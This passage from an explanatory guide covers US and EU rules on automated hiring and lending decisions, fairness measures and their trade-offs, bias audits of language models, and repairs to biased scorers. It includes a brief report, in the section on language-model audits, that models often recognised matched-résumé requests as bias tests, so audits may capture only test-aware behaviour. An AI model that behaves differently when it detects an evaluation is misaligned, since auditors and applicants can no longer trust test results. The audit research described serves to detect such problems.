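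Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. ArentFox Schiff put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Colorado's consumer protection statute counts each affected consumer separately, so failing to notify 1,600 people could in theory cost $32 million. Such a penalty is unlikely at first because, until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

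How much a rejected applicant learns will depend on the attorney general's rules. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would have required the company to give its principal reasons. The company could have cited "credit score and length of employment" but not "internal standards." If a score led to the rejection, the company would also have had to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, an employer rejects an applicant after software infers her socioeconomic status from her job history and where she lives, and the employer has to tell her so in the notice. Few employers would want to put that in writing, so a rule like this might discourage proxies more than the statute's own notice, which doesn't have to include reasons.

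In the same draft, the department asked the public to choose between two tests for whether the act covers a piece of software. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the choice would determine whether the act covers some of the most common recruiting tools. The department revised the draft on 6 October, so employers can no longer rely on the August wording.

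The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a public hearing for 26 October and confirmed that the final rules are due by 1 January, the day the act takes effect. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and other businesses objected to the short notice and to possible conflicts with existing laws. The attorney general's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, replied that such a statement is not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, wanted stronger rules.

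In practice the attorney general cannot penalise anyone immediately, because of a lawsuit by xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the 2024 act violated free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. The department objected to the duty to prevent disparities for much the same reasons that the Office of Legal Counsel gave against Title VII two months later.

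On 27 April a magistrate judge granted the parties' request for a pause. The order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces, bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. It also covers any law passed in that legislative session to replace the 2024 act. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days of the final rules, and the docket showed no such request by mid-November.

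The order does not limit this protection to xAI, so a company that sends no notices in January is probably safe from the attorney general for that month. But the company could have as little as two weeks to comply once the court rules, and the order does not stop applicants from bringing discrimination claims. xAI may have to rewrite its complaint, because the legislature has repealed the duty of care that xAI and the Justice Department challenged.

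### California and Illinois

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer companies and fewer systems than Colorado's act (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). They apply to a business only if its annual revenue exceeds about $28 million, it handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or it earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. They also cover only software that replaces a human decision. If a recruiter understands the software's score, considers it with the rest of the file and has authority to depart from it, Colorado's act covers the software but California's regulations don't. Both apply if the software rejects everyone below a cut-off.

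Under the California regulations, before a business uses the software, it must explain which personal data affect the output, what role people play in the decision, and how it would decide about someone who opts out. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An employer doesn't have to offer applicants either one if it uses the software solely to assess their ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose "without unlawfully discriminating". Employers that want this exception therefore have a reason to gather evidence that their software is accurate and fair. Software that predicts who will stay for twelve months might not qualify, because people who can do a job well may still leave it.

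A business must also write a risk assessment before it uses such software for a significant decision, though it has until the end of 2027 for uses that began earlier. Penalties are about $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if it is intentional.

The California Civil Rights Council's employment regulations prohibit employers from using an automated system that discriminates on a protected trait. They took effect on 1 October 2025 and apply to employers with five or more employees, even if the software only assists a human decision. The regulations define a proxy to include any characteristic closely correlated with a protected trait. Employers must keep the system's data for four years.

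The council left bias testing optional, but its rules let courts consider whether an employer tested, how recent and thorough the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. A California employer that wants credit for its tests will usually have to give up the kind of privilege that kept Workday's tests secret.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. An employer violates the act if it uses AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal, so an applicant does not have to prove intent. The act also prohibits employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must tell people when they use AI for these decisions, but the act does not require an audit. Applicants can complain to the state's human rights department and eventually go to court. An older Illinois statute requires employers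 to explain AI analysis of video interviews to applicants and get their consent before using it.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a bias audit of software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs or promotions in the city, if the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that condition narrowly. Software meets it only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached by other means, including by people.

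An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has reviewed it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. For the call-centre scorer, the ratio for women is 12% divided by 20%, or 0.6. The employer would have to publish that figure but could keep using the software, because the law sets no minimum ratio. The audit does not cover age or disability, and it does not test whether high scorers do the job better.

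If the software only issues scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity among higher scores. Suppose 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median. The ratio is 0.92, which looks harmless, but the same scores could put 200 men and only 120 women above the employer's actual cut-off. An employer that has never used the tool can also rely on an audit of other employers' data, even though their applicants may be quite different from its own.

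Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software falls within the definition and doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides the software falls outside it. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

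Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may be that even-handed, but the researchers suggested that employers' discretion over whether to publish could also explain the result. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply to it, because publishing the figure would give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. If the city finds out, a year of violations could cost an employer over $500,000, because each day of use counts separately.

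The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) suggests that the city often doesn't enforce the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make if they never received a notice, and it received only two in the law's first two years. When the comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

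### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and deciding on promotion or dismissal. The list also covers university admissions, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance. A vendor can claim an exemption for software that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the software profiles people, as a résumé scorer does.

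Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which the act calls the provider. It must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, document how the system works, design it so that people can oversee it, and certify that it meets the act's requirements before selling it. The data used to train and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people it will assess and, as far as possible, free of errors. The vendor must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The act does not specify a fairness measure or an acceptable level of bias. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that may help settle these questions, and delays to that work were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

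To check for ethnic bias, a vendor needs some information about ethnicity, which the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, generally forbids it to process. The AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems. A vendor may process data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, not pass them to others, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The GDPR does not give sex or age this special protection, so vendors can test for bias on those traits under the ordinary privacy rules. The exception does not require applicants to provide ethnic data, and a vendor whose customers never collected any will have little to test with.

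An employer that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, follow the vendor's instructions, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using the system on them, and it must tell its own workers and their representatives before using it on those workers. A person significantly harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Public bodies, banks that score borrowers, and insurers that price life or health cover must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, but most private employers do not have to.

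These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed here. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. A ban that has applied since February 2025 forbids employers to use AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission considers that the ban covers job interviews.

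The GDPR also restricts automated rejection today. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with their explicit consent. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the European Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A vendor whose customers use its scores to reject applicants might therefore be making automated decisions too.

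### One résumé screener in three cities

Suppose the call-centre company buys one résumé scorer and uses it in Denver, New York and Berlin. In each city the software rejects every applicant who scores below a cut-off, and recruiters read only the remaining résumés.

| | Denver | New York City | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | GDPR now; AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
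| Why they cover this tool | The score affects who is rejected | The employer relies on the score alone to reject people | The rejection is fully automated, and the AI Act lists recruitment as high-risk |
| Bias testing | None required | Independent audit by sex and race within the past year; no pass mark | Vendor must examine its data for bias under the AI Act; no set threshold |
| What applicants learn | That software is in use; after a rejection, its role and their rights, within 30 days | That software is in use, ten business days ahead | That the decision is automated and the logic involved; under the AI Act, an explanation on request |
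| Human review | On request, if commercially reasonable | None required | Required under the GDPR where consent or a contract permits automated rejection |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation, with enforcement paused by court order | $500 at first, then $1,500 per violation | €20 million or 4% of turnover under the GDPR; €15 million or 3% under the AI Act |
| If it disadvantages women | State and federal discrimination law | City, state and federal discrimination law | German equal treatment law |

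## Measuring whether a system treats groups fairly

New York City's law prescribes a calculation, but most of the other rules don't, so a company usually has to choose its own measure of fairness. The same system can pass one common measure and fail another, and better engineering seldom removes the conflict. A company that chooses its measure after seeing the results can therefore often find one that its system passes.

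### Comparing who gets through

The simplest measures require only each applicant's group and whether the system passed them. A group's selection rate is the number of its applicants who passed divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio, used in New York City's audits, is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose the call-centre company tries a new scorer on 1,000 applicants. Of the 600 in group A, 180 pass, which is 30%. Of the 400 in group B, 84 pass, which is 21%. The impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. That is below 0.8, so it counts as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. The scorer would have had to pass 96 people in group B, 12 more than it did, to reach 0.8.

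The rule has exceptions. According to the EEOC (2024), a smaller gap can also count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and could easily be due to chance.

To judge whether luck is a plausible explanation, auditors compare the gap with its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce if the system treated both groups alike. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use the standard formula:

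z = (a − b) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)]

Here a and b are the two selection rates, m and n are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the share of all applicants who passed. The denominator is the standard error. In the example, p is 26.4% and the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the 9-point gap is about 3.2 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 600 trials. By convention, auditors call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would occur by chance one time in twenty.

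Now suppose the company had tested only a tenth as many people, and that 18 of 60 passed in group A and 8 of 40 in group B. The impact ratio is 0.67, slightly worse than before. But the standard error has grown to 9 points, so the 10-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. If two more people from group B had passed, the ratio would have been 0.83. The company can conclude only that it hasn't tested enough people, not that the scorer is fair. The guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure used in the same way elsewhere.

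A company learns more from a confidence interval for the impact ratio than from a pass-or-fail verdict. With 1,000 applicants, the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.88, so the company can be confident that the scorer passes group B less often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. With 100 applicants, the interval runs from 0.32 to 1.38, so group B could face anything from a severe disadvantage to a clear advantage.

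Pass-fail verdicts close to a threshold can also change for reasons unrelated to the applicants. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran identical models under different numerical settings, such as less precise arithmetic, and checked whether the gap between groups stayed within five points. The verdict flipped in six of the 17 cases where the confidence interval contained the threshold, and in none of the 43 where it didn't.

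Very large samples create the opposite problem. If 30% of 6,000 people pass in one group and 28% of 4,000 in the other, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors and therefore statistically significant, but the impact ratio is 0.93. A company with millions of applicants will find a significant gap in almost every comparison, so it also has to decide how large a gap matters.

### Comparing mistakes

Selection rates don't measure who could do the job. Suppose the company gives all 1,000 applicants a paid trial shift, whatever their score, and finds that 40% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. Each applicant is then a true positive (qualified and passed), a false negative (qualified but rejected), a false positive (unqualified but passed) or a true negative (unqualified and rejected). Most fairness measures are ratios of these four counts, abbreviated TP, FN, FP and TN.

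| Measure | Formula, calculated for each group | What it tells the company |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ all applicants | How often members of the group pass |
| True positive rate | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | How often a qualified person passes |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | How often an unqualified person passes |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | How many of those who passed are qualified |
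| Calibration | Share qualified among people with score s = s | Whether a score means what it says |

Calibration applies to the scores, before anyone sets a cut-off. If a scorer is calibrated for both groups, applicants who score 0.63 are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they come from. Precision can still differ between the groups at a given cut-off, because one group's successful applicants may have scored just above it and the other's well above it.

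Imagine that the engineers revise the scorer so that it passes 60% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 240 | 120 |
| Qualified and passed | 144 | 72 |
| Unqualified and passed | 36 | 28 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 30% | 25% |
| Precision | 80% | 72% |

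The error rates are identical for both groups, and the impact ratio of 0.83 meets the four-fifths rule. But 28% of the people who passed from group B can't do the job, compared with 20% from group A. The scorer's precision differs only because a smaller share of group B was qualified to begin with. A recruiter who notices the difference has a reason to trust a pass less when the applicant comes from group B, which would hurt qualified people in that group.

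### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the relationship between these numbers. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

False positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

When p differs between two groups but precision is equal, the groups can't have equal values for both error rates. If the company wanted 80% precision in group B too, while still passing 60% of that group's qualified members, it would have to pass 18 unqualified people instead of 28. Group B's selection rate would then fall to 22.5% and the impact ratio to 0.75, so making a pass equally reliable in both groups would cause the scorer to fail the four-fifths rule. Passing equal shares of both groups would instead make the error rates unequal, as in the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

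Chouldechova studied COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the software, answered that defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and it supported both claims. Of the Black defendants, 51% had reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, so a rating that met Northpointe's standard had to have different error rates for the two groups.

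*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a cut-off. It considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score for qualified people is the same in both groups, and so is the average for unqualified people. All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or both groups have the same share of qualified people.

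In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals p, the share of the group that is qualified. Suppose qualified people have the same average score, x, in both groups, and unqualified people have the same average score, y, in both groups. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to p ÷ (1 − p) = y ÷ (1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. The exception is a system that is certain and correct about everyone, because then x is 1 and y is 0, which makes the right-hand side undefined.

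Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' shares are nearly equal. Their proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a recruiter who rates applicants from 0 to 1. A company that drops its scorer and goes back to human judgment will face the same conflict, although it may no longer have the data to detect it.

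The theorems do not make every disparity unavoidable. Suppose that 54 of the 84 people the original scorer passed from group B had been qualified and 30 had not. It would have passed only 45% of group B's qualified applicants, with a precision of 64%. If its figures for group A matched the revised scorer's, it would have treated group B worse on every measure, and the revised scorer shows that this was avoidable. Both theorems also take the recorded shares of qualified applicants as given, so part of the conflict may come from a flawed measure of who is qualified.

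### Choosing a measure for hiring, lending and fraud checks

In hiring, the case for selection rates is mostly practical. US disparate impact claims start from them, and a company can calculate them without knowing who was qualified. Few employers will pay 1,000 people to work a trial shift to find that out. True positive rates are closer to what a capable applicant cares about, which is having the same chance as equally capable people from other groups. An employer that can afford to give even a random sample of applicants a trial would get a rough estimate of these rates. Precision matters most to the recruiters who have to rely on a pass.

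The case for calibration is stronger in lending, because the lender eventually sees who repays and creditworthiness is the main justification that courts accept for a disparity. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited 79,251 personal loans made through an online US platform in 2019. They point out that a low approval rate or a high interest rate may simply reflect higher risk, which limits what an impact ratio can show.

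Comparing default rates is also misleading. A lender might approve everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of 2% and most in the other have a risk of 8%, the second group will default about four times as often, even though the lender held both to the same standard.

Coots and colleagues compared profits instead. If a lender prices risk accurately, its loans should earn about the same return from every group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men returned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. The platform was therefore charging women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little. The researchers couldn't see the platform's risk scores, so they trained a model on the same inputs. It overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk,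 which probably explains much of the difference in profits. Because Black borrowers were among the riskiest groups, an audit that compared only approval or interest rates could easily have concluded that the platform was treating them unfairly.

Adding race and sex to the model corrected the errors, but US lending law forbids lenders from using them. The profit test also covers only people who received loans, so a lender could reject creditworthy Black applicants at random, charge the rest correctly and still pass.

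A fraud check burdens the people it flags, for example with an interview or a frozen payment. The false positive rate therefore deserves the most weight, because it is the share of honest people who bear that burden. In a useful analogy from sentencing, Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, then among people who don't reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is proportional to the difference between their false positive rates. Suppose an insurer freezes each flagged claim for 30 days, and flags 2% of honest customers in group A and 4% in group B. Honest customers then wait an extra 0.6 days on average in group A and 1.2 days in group B.

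An impact ratio can hide this difference. If the insurer counts not having money frozen as the favourable outcome, the rates are 98% for group A and 96% for group B, a ratio of 0.98, although group B's honest customers are twice as likely to have their money frozen. A company that measures a rare harm should compare the rates of the harm itself.

The false positive rate is hard to measure in insurance fraud detection, since an insurer knows the truth only about the claims it investigates. It records undetected fraud as honest claims. If it investigates one group's claims more often, it will find more fraud there, and that group will look riskier in the next model's training data. To get a fair comparison, the insurer would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims from each group.

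### How a test can mislead

All of these measures require the company to know each person's group, and often it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million job applications that the vendor pymetrics scored between 2018 and 2022, and about 60% had no information on race. Such gaps can distort the results when people who don't state their group differ from those who do. Suppose 100 of the 400 people in group B don't state their group, and only 10 of those 100 pass. The company would count 74 passes among the other 300, a rate of 24.7%, and report an impact ratio of 0.82, although the true ratio is still 0.70.

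New York City requires auditors to leave out people whose sex or race is unknown and to report how many there were. The worked example in *Bias Audit*, the city rule that sets out the calculation, omits 250 such people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors may not infer people's race or sex, even if the hiring software itself does so.

US lenders generally may not ask borrowers their race except for mortgages, so auditors have to infer it. Coots and colleagues used a method, also used by regulators, that estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and address. They caution that this method may substantially understate racial disparities. Putting some people in the wrong group could cause this, because each group's average would then include members of other groups.

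An employer gains little by not collecting the data. Under the 1978 guidelines, which the EEOC has proposed to rescind, federal agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer failed to keep the required records and employs few members of the group compared with the group's share of the local labour market.

#### Results pooled from many customers

Pymetrics asked applicants to play online games and used the results to recommend whom to consider for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, it recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. A quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those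 positions at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

Pooling hides such disparities because a high rate in one job offsets a low rate in another. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet could recommend men and women at equal rates overall. New York City's worked example pools data this way, using a vendor's results from several employers. An employer whose vendor reports a ratio of 0.90 should ask for the ratio for its own jobs.

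Testing hundreds of positions at the usual threshold flags some fair ones by chance. The researchers first found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of positions, which fell to 10.6% after they corrected for the number of tests. They also excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated their race, so they probably missed some disparities.

Pooling the stages of a hiring process can mislead in the same way. At Barcelona's public employment agency, women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference. Yet *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found an impact ratio of 0.786 between the sexes in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries. The 1978 guidelines encourage employers to look at the final result first, and enforcement agencies usually pursue a single stage only if the whole process has an adverse impact. Courts are stricter,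 and in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse an employer's discriminatory test.

#### Overlapping groups

Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply, and a system selects 30% of Black men and of white women but 20% of Black women and of white men. The selection rate is 25% for each race and each sex. However, the system selects Black women only two-thirds as often as white women, and a company that tests race and sex separately won't detect this gap.

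New York City requires auditors to test combinations of race and sex. In its worked example, every ratio for a single trait is at least 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. That ratio is based on 17 women, 7 of whom were selected. If the employer had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

A ratio that one person can move so far is close to useless, and no statistical method can fully fix it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that evidence from only a few people may never be conclusive, however large the gap. New York City lets auditors exclude a category from the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they still publish its numbers and selection rate. According to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), auditors use this exemption, which can exclude the groups most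 exposed to bias. A company can do better by combining several years of data for the same job, or by reading a small group's rejected applications one by one.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how much of the apparent harm to overlapping groups is noise. He applied several fairness corrections to models trained on US census data. When a correction narrowed the gap by race or by sex, it made results worse across combinations of the two in 69.9% of cases. However, two runs of an uncorrected model that differed only in their random starting point produced the same pattern 55% of the time. Reporting only the 69.9% therefore greatly exaggerates the harm, which auditors can avoid by running the same test twice before interpreting any change.

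#### People who never applied

A selection rate counts only applicants. Say the company requires a video recording, and 100 more people from group B start the form but give up at that step. Counting them as rejected would reduce group B's selection rate to 84 out of 500 and the impact ratio to 0.56. Under the guidelines, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if the employer's actions discouraged one group disproportionately. A company can check for this by recording where people abandon the form, although it will rarely know which group they belonged to. It also won't see those who read the advertisement and never started.

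The ratio can also get worse when a company does something helpful. If wider advertising draws 600 applicants from group B instead of 400, many with little experience, 108 might pass. That is 24 more than before, but the group's selection rate is now 18% and the impact ratio has fallen from 0.70 to 0.60. Under the guidelines, agencies can disregard a gap if special recruiting made the applicant pool unusual.

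### Audits of language models

Many newer systems read résumés or loan files with large language models, the general-purpose text software behind chatbots. Researchers usually audit them by submitting the same file several times and changing only the applicant's name or stated race. Economists have long tested human recruiters this way. In a 2022 experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, which favoured white-sounding names by 1.6 percentage points.

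Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated that experiment with 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model answered yes or no to 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs, and the two applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, invited applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 points more often, a larger gap than human recruiters showed. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in a small Llama model from Meta, though two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

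The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap on either trait. Gao and colleagues describe the shift after GPT-3.5 Turbo as a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' efforts to correct the older bias caused it. This is plausible, but their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model.

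In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. When the file stated the race, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. All eight models tested, from three companies, suggested higher rates for Black applicants. When only a name indicated race, the gaps fell to 1.3 points for approval and 0.10 points for interest.

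*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also told the models the applicant's race. Four of its five models produced larger gaps in interest rates than an earlier study had found in actual mortgage lending after accounting for the same kinds of financial information. The result for names is the more realistic guide because few lenders would put an applicant's race in the file. The models in Bowen and colleagues' study date from 2023 and 2024.

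The approval result also shows that the four-fifths rule can miss discrimination when most people succeed. GPT-4 Turbo approved about 91% of the applications overall, so a gap of 8.5 points gives an impact ratio of roughly 0.91. A lender could report that ratio as a pass even though the model was explicitly marking people down for their race.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. They planned 36 comparisons between groups in advance, and none showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, on a base rate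 of 56%.

A finding of no difference is only as reliable as the test's ability to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some of the data, and their method reliably detected the larger ones. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported for charitable aid, but their test was not sensitive enough to rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage.

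Vohra and Ravikiran also found that an audit's design can matter as much as the applicant's race. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to the largest racial difference. When all four candidates had identical files, the models always declared a tie, and when asked later, they usually identified the request as a bias test. A company that checks a vendor's model with obviously matched résumés may therefore learn only how the model behaves when the test is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by giving the candidates different qualifications and balancing these across races. The models rarely recognised this version as a test.

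Other audits also show that the set-up matters. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 roles and found little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But when they asked a model to choose between two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly affected its choice. Numerical scores generally distinguished better-qualified candidates more reliably than pass-or-fail answers did. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared 13 models and found effects that varied with the model, the type of job and the combination of race and sex, with no consistent direction.

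These audits give little support to the assumption that a language model will always favour white men, and recent evidence from hiring suggests small gaps or none when only the name changes. But they don't justify trusting any particular product. Bowen and colleagues eliminated the approval gap in GPT-4 Turbo by adding an instruction to "use no bias", so if a vendor rewrites its system's instructions after testing, the system may behave differently.

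Swapping names also measures less than the impact ratio does. It shows whether the model reacts to the name when everything else is equal, which is close to a test for disparate treatment. But real applicants differ in more than their names, and a model that ignores names could still mark down gaps in employment and so reject more women who had taken time off to raise children. A name-swapping audit would not detect this. A company that screens with a language model therefore also needs to calculate selection rates for its own applicants for each job, using the same instructions and answer format that it uses in practice.

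## Repairing a system that fails, and why repairs fall short

Suppose the call-centre company finds that its scorer passes 20% of men and 12% of women, a gap too large to be chance. Before giving up on the scorer, its engineers can change the target, the training data, the inputs, the training procedure or the cut-off, or the company can rely less on the scores. It makes sense to try these roughly in that order, because the first few address the causes of the gap and the later ones mostly adjust the result. But the later ones are often quicker, so a team with a deadline will be tempted to try them first.

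### Changing the target and the data

No later repair can fully make up for a wrong target. If women left the call centre because of the night shifts, the engineers could predict how many calls a new employee resolves in the third month instead of whether she stays twelve months. The main difficulty is getting the data, but Black, Koepke and colleagues note in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that a company can often build a new target from records it already has. They cite research on US tax audits, in which models that predicted how much money an audit would recover had less disparate impact than models that predicted whether there was fraud.

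The new target may have its own bias. If some customers hang up on agents with foreign accents, those agents will resolve fewer calls. A fairness test won't detect this, so the company would need an independent check, such as supervisors grading anonymous transcripts.

If the target is sound, better data may help. More files from a small group reduce the noise in its scores, and a new input, such as a short typing test, might reveal the ability of people with unusual résumés. Black and colleagues point out that gains in the model's overall accuracy can offset the cost of collecting such data. But the data take time to collect, and a company that predicts twelve-month retention has to wait twelve months for each new result.

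Reweighting the existing files is faster. Suppose 1,200 of the 3,000 men in the old files (40%) met the target, but only 500 of the 2,000 women (25%) did. Across both sexes, the share is 34%. The engineers count each woman who met the target as 1.36 people and each woman who didn't as 0.88. For men, the weights are 0.85 and 1.10. In the weighted files, 34% of each sex met the target, so the training procedure is less likely to mark down features that are common among women.

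The scorer then learns from records that differ from what happened. That is an improvement if the 15-point gap came from prejudiced recruiters, but if the gap reflected a real difference between applicants, the scores will no longer match how people turn out. The company can't tell from the old files which is true, so it may not discover the failure until it has results for new applicants.

### Removing proxies

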